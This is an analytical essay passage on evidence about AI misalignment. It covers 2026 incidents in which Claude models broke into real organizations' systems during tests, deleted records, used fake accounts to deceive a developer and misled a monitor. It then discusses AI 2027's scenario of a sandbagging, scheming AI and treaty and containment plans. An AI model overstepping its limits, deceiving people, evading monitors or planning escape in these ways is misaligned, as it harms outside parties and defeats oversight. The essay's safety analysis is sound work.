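A harmless record is not enough to tell the three explanations apart, because it only limits their combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts something catastrophic in one task in 10,000, is able to succeed in one attempt in 100, and gets past the safeguards in one in 10 of those cases. It will cause one catastrophe per 10 million tasks on average, so a million tasks will pass without one about 90% of the time. A second model that attempts a catastrophe only once in 10 million tasks, but is always able to succeed and faces no safeguards, would be just as likely to have a harmless record.

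If the first model's successor is able to succeed in half of its attempts, the expected number of catastrophes per million tasks rises from 0.1 to 5, or to 25 if the successor also gets past the safeguards half the time. More ability doesn't change the expected number for the second model. To know which kind of model a company has, an observer must look at what the model attempts, including the attempts that fail.

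### Break-ins during tests

Some examples of such attempts emerged in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. It found a fourth incident in August. All four happened during exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because the environment had been set up wrongly.

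Anthropic later reran parts of the first three incidents with altered evidence, to find out what would have made each model stop.

| Model | What it did | What affected its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and stopped in reruns only when the evidence against this was unambiguous |
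| An internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | Stopped when it realized they were real, but kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise; attacked much less often when given clues that it was not |
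| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic had not yet reviewed these runs when it published its risk report.

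The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. The incidents are unusually informative because, with the safeguards off and the isolation broken, only the models' aims and the limits of their ability prevented worse harm.

The incidents give mixed evidence about the models' aims. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model pursued any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. That is evidence against a plan to take over, and some of the models tried to stop the task. But a system that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish an exercise is not benign in the ordinary sense, and the fake accounts in the British test were meant to deceive someone. Anthropic also admits that the research model may have stood down by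 luck, since it usually carried on when researchers reran the same situation.

Milder cases occurred during more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the break-ins. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything in these cases, so the unusual setting of a hacking exercise cannot explain them.

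### Anthropic's account of the causes

Anthropic's explanation changed within weeks. In July it treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognize it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however allowed it to continue. It named recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, as the second fault.

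The company traces part of the problem to training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as impossible tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating. Even afterward, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

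To find out what such faults can do, researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. They then put it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. This fits the earlier experiments in which cheating on coding tasks led to wider misalignment. But Anthropic does not think it explains everything. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single root cause. One possible explanation is that the models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many training environments are simulations.

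Anthropic attributes the milder cases to what it calls persistence, or working around an obstacle when the model should stop. A Korean summary of its findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them. But users give models vague tasks every day, so the company cannot rely on perfect instructions.

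Most of these causes involve choices. Anthropic and its partners could have isolated the tests properly, and Anthropic could have produced training environments more slowly. But Anthropic could not choose what a flawed environment teaches a model, and it learned some of this only after the damage.

The incidents also bear on the claim that Anthropic would probably notice a misaligned model in time. Its pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe. When researchers later ran the monitoring system described in the risk report on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic has since built monitors that block such actions as they happen, and these caught the behavior reliably. Still, METR's doubts about detection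 look well founded, since Mythos 5 misled a monitor apparently without trying to.

### Whether developers can afford to fail

Failures like these do not necessarily count against optimism, because they might be what developers need to improve. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and several commenters debated this in November 2025 under his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He had a fairly good opinion of current models but expected alignment to get much harder once people had to oversee systems smarter than themselves.

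One reply came from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argued that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He thought this would work because no single new model would be able to take over, given that new models need enormous capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been very smooth. Like DeepMind, he expected each aligned model to help align its successor, which would be less capable than its helper for most of its training.

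Hubinger agreed that a sudden takeover by one new model was unlikely, and that using each model to align the next was the main hope. But he worried that a misaligned model would not need to take over itself. If developers used it to design its successor, it could pass on its own aims and leave any takeover to later, more capable systems. He also expected the gap between one model and the next to widen. Another commenter, who had worked on Epoch AI's capabilities index, disagreed because the index had risen in a straight line, and argued that whether progress looks exponential depends on the unit. Hubinger pointed to the exponential growth in AI revenue and in the length of tasks that models can complete, but accepted that the measurement was tricky.

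The disagreement is largely about whether people can repair a failed step. If each of ten successive models has a 5% chance of failing to pass on good aims, all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time. If developers catch and repair four out of five failures, the risk per step falls to 1% and the chance of ten good steps rises to about 90%. Garriga-Alonso expects a high repair rate because developers can examine a suspect model at length with the previous model's help. Hubinger fears that some failures would themselves lower the repair rate, because a misaligned model would be helping with the checks. It might sabotage an experiment just by reversing a sign, which it could do without much visible reasoning. Even if people discovered that a model was misaligned, they might not know how to fix it.

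The comparison with bridges helps only up to a point, because a collapsed bridge is obvious and has no influence on the engineers who investigate it.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. He told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models", so developers do not have to solve the whole problem on the first attempt. But he said that alignment is still "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. His argument holds only if progress is gradual and developers find each fault before the next model makes it more dangerous.

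The incidents of 2026 partly support him. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 break-in, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In a separate test with coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks better training environments and more alignment training caused these declines.

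But finding the faults took a long time. Anthropic discovered the January Opus 4.6 incident in August, after training several newer models, and had begun to look only because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. When the "very low" rating came out in February, one break-in had already happened and nobody at the company knew. Some of the improvement was also unplanned. Biased reasoning had been declining in Claude models before Anthropic tracked it closely, as a side effect of training changes made for other reasons. Those changes generalized favorably, but a developer cannot count on that happening again.

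### What a good record is evidence for

A good record with weak systems is strong evidence against the danger of a careless misaligned model. If such a model revealed a plan to seize power in one task in 10,000, the chance that it would get through 50,000 closely watched tasks without doing so would be less than 1%. Weak models are useful to study because a model that is bad at hiding its plans will reveal them. But a clean record does not rule out scheming unless separate evidence shows that the model lacks the skill or foresight to wait until it can succeed.

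The record is also better evidence about the next model, which the company will probably train in much the same way, than about much later ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told Transformer that baseline methods for using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected, but that many things will start to break once models far exceed human ability. Developers would then be relying on a record from weaker models that never had the same opportunities.

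Better evidence would come from a model that had the ability and opportunity to do serious harm, believed the situation was real, and still declined. That is difficult to arrange safely, because a simulation protects the public but a model that recognizes it may behave differently. In the simulated break-in, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in tests because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Better training would mean that Leike's method is working, while greater awareness would make the models' good record weaker evidence of what they will do outside tests.

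## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

Anthropic's models of mid-2026 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a future model that could cause one, and a committee that must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model and AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee holds back and humans stay in control, but only because many other things then go right.

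Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors based AI 2027 on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They set it in 2027 because, when they published, they thought that was the single most likely year for such AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its own research. By January 2027 its models can double or triple how fast it improves its algorithms. (METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is similar, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.) Chinese spies steal one of the models in February, and by August the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. Meanwhile OpenBrain has built Agent-3, which does part of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. This lets it think for longer, but people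 can no longer read its thoughts.

Agent-4 follows in September. Every copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and often could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore wants to succeed and to keep doing research, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

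OpenBrain's researchers notice two warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when the researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do the tasks badly. Tools that scan its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Neither sign is proof, and the tools have given false alarms before. Then a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. After a public outcry, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

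The committee votes 6–4 in both endings. It votes to carry on in the ending where humans go extinct and to slow down in the ending where they keep control, so the outcome depends on how two members vote.

### From the vote to a treaty

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of the model about its research. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding a great deal that it learned about how to read an AI's internal workings. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

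Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, so people can see how it reaches its conclusions. It is still misaligned, because it was trained in largely the same way as Agent-4, and it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. People try many training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and find a method that produces the aims they intended. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps them check Safer-3, whose reasoning humans cannot read, and in April Safer-4 is far more intelligent than any human in every field.

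OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To restore it, the President makes five rival American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. OpenBrain is ahead again by February. In July the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only an AI designed to enforce their treaty.

The table lists what has to go well after the vote.

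| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Agent-4 does not escape while it is still running | Fact about AI |
| OpenBrain brings in outside critics and shuts down its best model | Developer's choice |
| Isolated copies of Agent-4 cannot keep their lies consistent | Fact about AI |
| OpenBrain accepts a weaker model and does not train its reasoning to look good | Developer's choice |
| Readable reasoning reveals a model's aims, and a model that reasons this way is still an excellent researcher | Fact about AI |
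| The US government pools computing power, and rival companies cooperate | Government's choice, with other developers |
| There is an alignment method that researchers can find within about three months | Fact about AI |
| China does not go to war as it falls behind | Government's choice |
| More computing power is enough to regain the lead | Fact about AI |
| Each aligned model can check a more intelligent successor | Fact about AI |
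| China's AI, which is misaligned, prefers a bargain to a fight | Fact about AI |
| Both governments accept the treaty and replace their chips | Governments' choice |
| The new chips and the AI that runs on them really enforce the treaty | Fact about AI |
| Nobody on the committee uses AI to seize power | Choice by company leaders and officials |

Eight of the fourteen steps are facts about AI, though another reader might divide the story differently. Some of these facts depend partly on choices. For example, OpenBrain's security affects whether Agent-4 can escape. But no vote could make an alignment method exist or make a model's written reasoning honest.

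Some steps go well despite poor choices. OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 of sabotage. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that the company still uses it to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because people can hardly keep up with the research on their own. In February, Safer-3 lists a deal with China among the President's options, but he chooses to try to win the race. Before OpenBrain builds Safer-4, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time because they know they will not be able to detect a mistake afterward, but the company goes ahead.

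The treaty is also a strange kind of success, because Americans have kept control of their AI but China's leaders have lost control of theirs. DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, and the public treaty serves as cover for the bargain between the two systems. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but the Chinese government doesn't know about the bargain. Around 2030, AI systems help to overthrow that government.

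### The authors' view of their own ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation. Then they asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same point in the story. They think slowing down was the better choice but do not endorse many of the later decisions. They say that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that people muddle through partly by luck. They also find it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming.

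They nevertheless think that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending. According to a footnote, most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all, because they think their systems will be aligned anyway. The group itself recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Harms's objections

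Max Harms reviewed the scenario in April 2025 in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is Soares's organization, but Harms was writing only for himself. He praised the forecast and thought the race ending was realistic, but wrote that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Of the nine objections he raises, six are about leaders, states and politics rather than how easy AI is to align. Two are about AI, and one is about biology.

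Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to leading people, so they would probably ask for better oversight when they needed a different kind of mind. He holds this view loosely because engineering-minded people such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman might influence them. In the story, public anger also pushes the committee toward slowing down, but only 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Harms takes this to mean that most people still aren't taking AI seriously.

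Concern has since grown inside the companies. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, report that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. This makes it easier to imagine a company voting to slow down, but it is weaker evidence of how presidents would act.

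Harms also thinks the story overestimates how well people coordinate. If one country went back to weaker models, he expects the other would overtake it. If both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries and continue there. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He is also not sure that OpenBrain would have a lead to give up. He expects the leading American companies to stay close together, and he would not be surprised if China had caught up by August 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that the race between companies did look closer than before, but still expected one of them to get a couple of months ahead within a few years.

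His next objection is that both countries would cheat by continuing their research in secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered this and assume that each side would suspect the other of hiding data centers. If both countries switched off all their known chips, a hidden site with 5% of the former computing power could still do research about 5% as fast as before, and whichever country was better at hiding would eventually get ahead. They still call switching off the chips the most reliable option, though an extremely costly one. They also describe an option in which the known chips keep running and attached devices report what the chips are doing. Hidden sites would matter less in that case, because a small one could not compete with the large monitored ones.

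Such devices would have to withstand tampering, and whether they can depends partly on what is technically possible. Choussat and Khoja argue that the two countries could manage without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. If they are right, whether a deal holds depends less on what engineers can build than on whether governments let the auditors in. In the scenario, too, the first attempt at a deal fails for political reasons, although engineers on both sides think verification would work.

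Harms's remaining political objections concern domestic power. He finds it implausible that the 2028 election would be so free of partisanship. He expects Trump to try for a third term, which would either end the cooperation or lead Trump to use AI to win. He also does not see what would keep politics stable amid international tension, fears of oligarchy and claims that owning an AI is slavery. Even if all this went well, a few people might end up with far too much power.

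AI 2027 largely shares that last worry. In its story, the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly because some members are idealistic and partly because others fear whistleblowers. But AI 2027 says the committee could plausibly either give up its power later or keep it permanently.

One of the two objections about AI, if right, would end the story almost at once. Harms expects Agent-4 to have read *AI 2027*, to realize that a committee might shut it down, and to escape from its data centers as a precaution. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-4 would do better to stay and seem loyal, because it would then get to design its successor, whereas people would probably notice an escape eventually. They admit they could be wrong, since Agent-4 might find it hard to make a successor loyal to itself, and escaped copies could act without human approval. The break-ins of 2026 do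 not settle whether Agent-4 would escape, because those models were trying to finish a task, not to avoid being shut down.

The other objection is that researchers find the alignment method by changing the training until a model's thoughts look right, which selects for models that seem safe. Some of those models may only have learned to keep bad aims out of their written reasoning. Harms agrees that it helps to make models think in English and to avoid training the thoughts directly, but he wants a clearer warning that the danger remains.

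A 2025 LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, also questions this step. The plan needs models that are superhuman researchers and whose reasoning people can read, and such models may not exist. But Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the whole story becomes more optimistic if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, because misalignment will be much easier to notice. The evidence from late 2026 is not encouraging, since Lindsey reported that the written reasoning of the newest models was becoming less informative.

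In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 says it could design a "mirror life" organism, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, that would probably destroy the biosphere. Harms thinks such an organism would be harder to make and less deadly than Safer-3 claims. If Harms is right, the world of the ending is slightly safer than AI 2027 describes, so this biological objection does not make the ending less plausible.

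### What the vote could achieve

Harms does not question how quickly the researchers find an alignment method, although this may be the luckiest step. Safer-1 makes research go 20 times faster, so three months with its help equal about five years of ordinary research. That assumes alignment research speeds up as much as other research, and nobody knows whether it would. If the problem needed 20 years of ordinary research, OpenBrain would have to spend a year on it while DeepCent continued to advance. The committee would have had the same evidence in October and cast the same votes, but the slowdown would probably have failed.

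A committee in this position does not know which situation it is in. In the following example, all the percentages are invented.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of success if it races | Chance of success if it slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is aligned and the warning signs are false alarms | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| The AI is misaligned, but researchers can fix it in time | 30% | 0% | 50% |
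| The AI is misaligned, and they cannot fix it in time | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Slowing down is risky in the first situation because a less careful rival may take the lead. In the second, later choices by companies and governments can still ruin the chance that the slowdown creates. Overall, racing succeeds 30% of the time and slowing down 39%, so slowing down is the right choice even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

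The ranking depends on the first column of probabilities. If the committee were 80% sure that its AI was aligned, with 10% for each of the other situations, racing would succeed 80% of the time and slowing down only 69%. The four members who vote to race may therefore care about safety as much as the other six but have more confidence in the training. By October, neither group can do much about the situation in the third row, though earlier decisions might have made it less likely. Before the vote, only about ten experienced researchers with access to OpenBrain's secret models were working on how to align superhuman AI, and the company had given up readable reasoning in March.

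## AI 2040: Plan A and what a treaty leaves to luck

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers have about three months to find an alignment method. An agreement between governments could give them years. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much safer that would be. In July 2026, he and five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed plan for such an agreement.

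### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to prevent an AI takeover. A fifth plan, E, covers the case where hardly anyone tries.

| Plan | Who makes a serious effort | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
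| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

An AI-generated abstract of the post puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. On these figures, people have a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan E, even though they make almost no effort. That is compatible with Karnofsky's guess that the chance is more than 10% in a similarly careless world. Moving from Plan E to Plan A cuts the risk by 68 percentage points, which leaves 7%.

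If extra effort never turns a success into a failure, then AI turns out safe enough without much help in 25% of cases, the outcome depends on effort in 68%, and even ten years of work is too little in 7%. The 68% probably overstates how much choices matter. Governments are more likely to sign a strong agreement if AI progress is slow or an early accident has alarmed them, and either of those would also make misalignment easier to catch. Some of the 68% may therefore be due to those conditions. For a single researcher, who decides little of this, nearly all of it is luck.

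According to the abstract, Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. The reason may be that slightly improving a likely future can be worth more than making an unlikely one more likely. Work that made Plan A one percentage point more likely at the expense of Plan E would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. If there were a 40% chance of ending up with Plan D, work that cut its risk by 3 points would lower the overall risk by 1.2 points.

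### The agreement in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it is meant as a recommendation instead of a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains its unusual rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the authors would expect and may even try to thwart the Americans. The scenario therefore takes Chinese decisions as given and treats only American ones as choices.

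AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China. Both countries stop training new models for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. They then let AI improve again under a shared limit on its capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. They build superintelligence only when they believe alignment is solved.

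Even during this slowdown, the economy grows by about 85% in a year. By 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, though everyone receives a generous dividend.

Kokotajlo names four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries should prevent AI from improving itself at full speed. Companies should publish how they train their most advanced models, although conversations with customers would stay private. Many companies in many countries should reach a similar level. If the agreement collapses, each side should be able to destroy the chips the other has added since signing.

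The treaty would not require the two governments to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the others. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then run at sites that both countries monitor. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion. Until it was ready, inspectors could visit data centers and check that the chips were switched off.

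Friedman, who criticizes the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less confident about the equipment. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists many essential systems that do not exist yet, and core work that is late or has not begun.

Each measure uses a decision to settle something that would otherwise be left to luck, but it works only if some other fact is favorable.

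| Measure | Luck it replaces | Luck it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A shared limit on capabilities | Takeoff happens to be slow | Nobody can build dangerous AI with a few chips |
| Monitoring of chips | Rival countries happen to hold back | The hidden chips are too few to matter |
| Published research | The leading company happens to notice its own mistakes | Outsiders can recognize a dangerous method when they see it |
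| Many developers at a similar level | A single leader happens to use its power well | None of the many developers does irreparable harm |
| Guarded data centers for expert-level AI | The first such AI happens to be aligned | It cannot escape or quietly ruin the research |
| Years of alignment work | Alignment happens to take only months | It does not take longer than the treaty lasts |
| Chips that a rival can destroy | The treaty never collapses | The threat does not provoke an attack |

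### Cheap algorithms

Counting chips helps only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. According to an estimate in Google DeepMind's safety plan, better algorithms halve that need about every eight months. After ten years, or 15 halvings, a training run that first needed 100,000 chips would need about three. If algorithms improved at half that rate, the run would need about 550 chips. At a tenth of the rate it would need about 35,000, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding. The trend might not continue this steadily, because researchers find many improvements only by experimenting on large numbers of chips.

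So *AI 2040* also tries to slow down research on algorithms. Compulsory publication should help a little, since a company has less reason to look for a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader replied that whoever uses an improvement first still benefits. Another mentioned an argument that openness could attract researchers, because they like to publish. The second reader also said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

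One commenter wanted to restrict research itself. Most progress in AI has come from researchers who shared their ideas freely, including the Google team that published the design behind today's language models. If researchers keep doing this, one of them may publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, which would make limits on data centers useless. The commenter would allow only people with security clearance to work with advanced ideas, and would make it a crime to pass them on.

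A Plan A author replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, but was open to them if there were political will and the harm could be reduced. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the low-compute algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad news and put the probability of extinction within three years at 95%. The restrictions were mainly meant to gain time in which somebody might find a way out, so this stricter plan also depends on luck.

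The best reason to expect no such algorithm is that nothing quite like it has happened before. A commenter on the forum version of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that new designs rarely appear that suddenly work with far less computing power than the leading models use, and saw no reason for the search to intensify under Plan A. But by the mid-2030s the plan would create an enormous number of expert-level AI researchers. Unless monitors kept them from working on this subject, the historical rate would be a poor guide to the chance of such a discovery.

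### Secret projects

If inspectors trace 98.5% of the chips, a government could be hiding the other 1.5%. According to Alexander, the project calculated that a secret effort with that many chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

That answer depends on how much extra computing power speeds up research. If doubling the chips doubles the speed of research, 1.5% of the chips would take about 67 years to do what all of them could do in one year. If speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips, they would take about eight years. A secret project could also copy whatever the open projects publish. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

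Kokotajlo thinks secret projects are a reason to keep developing AI. If the open projects stopped, a hidden one would eventually overtake them, but governments that allow some progress can adjust its speed to stay ahead. He adds that the open projects should still go fairly slowly, because a hidden project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them.

A commenter on the announcement proposed instead that governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the factories' machines. A secret AI would then have no huge data centers or robot industry to take over and would have to build its own, which spies would probably notice. Under Plan A, both would already exist. The commenter also thought that most chips wear out after about five years and that a hidden project could not easily replace them. One of the plan's authors thought the proposal was plausibly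 as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have more of an advantage in a world with little computing power. The author was unsure which effect would be larger.

Governments can affect the number of missing chips before any treaty exists. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for China's chips, and therefore unable to prove that it was complying with a deal, even if both sides wanted one. He would either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

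### Alignment in the time gained

Kokotajlo thinks a few months is not nearly enough time to solve alignment, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful about a decade that also produces a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and 100 times as fast, who might finish in a few years.

The argument is circular unless developers can get useful work from AI before they know that it is aligned. *AI 2040* relies on guarding the AI systems closely. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately build misaligned models to test whether they could break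 out. Alexander admits that none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops AI development at the level of human experts.

Like the monitoring in Google DeepMind's plan, these precautions are better at preventing escape than at ensuring good research. If a billion copies of a model share a mistaken idea, they will all recommend the same mistake.

Nate Soares has a similar doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably agree on wrong answers. He believes that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with methods like today's, and that people would be unlikely to listen if told this. But he thinks an especially competent and lucky humanity might heed the warnings and switch to what *AI 2040* calls Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development. He therefore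 doesn't consider attempting Plan A completely hopeless, though he expects the plan itself to fail.

*AI 2040* allows the pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt the plan. Greenblatt's figure is lower, at 7%, but it covers only an AI takeover, so the two may not disagree.

### The people who read the evidence

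Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot verify that officials will interpret the results honestly. Those officials have to decide whether a strange reading from a data center is an error or a sign of cheating, and whether a company has shown that its new model is safe.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI that they wrongly believe is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the first years, before they have had time to learn. The scenario's appendix on failures describes how regulators could defer too much to companies, officials could underestimate risks because they want to succeed, and a leader could decide to race ahead and dare the world to respond.

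A commenter on the announcement described a more ordinary failure. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect it also makes the AI smarter, and they write to the American regulator, whose 200 employees are busy with complaints about bias and a data center that harms fish. By the time the regulator acts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it may also make models more inclined to scheme. The president must then use a technical measurement to persuade other leaders to give up a method their companies already use.

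Nobody in this story cheats on a large scale or hides a chip. The commenter concluded that regulators could not slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two, and had much more confidence in governments' ability to control physical objects. If algorithms improved at half speed, the training run in the earlier calculation would need only about 550 chips after ten years.

Published research offers some protection, because outside scientists can spot what an official missed. In one of the practice games Kokotajlo's group runs, the players limited computing power but did not require openness. Alignment research made little progress for several years, since few people could work with the AI systems and the systems could not help. Then a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls about two such games.

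### How long the treaty lasts

The arms control agreements between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine strained them until they were suspended in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, by Alexander's account, lasted barely two years. Friedman reports that *AI 2040* gives its own agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

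If the danger is the same every year, a 48% chance of the treaty failing over ten years means about 6% a year. The treaty would then have a 72% chance of lasting five years, 52% of lasting ten and 27% of lasting twenty. This is the main reason "AI 2040: Plan A" does not recommend going as slowly as possible. Every extra year gives researchers more time, but it also adds to the chance that a war over Taiwan or a hostile new government will end the agreement. In practice, the danger might fall as the institutions mature or rise as AI becomes more powerful.

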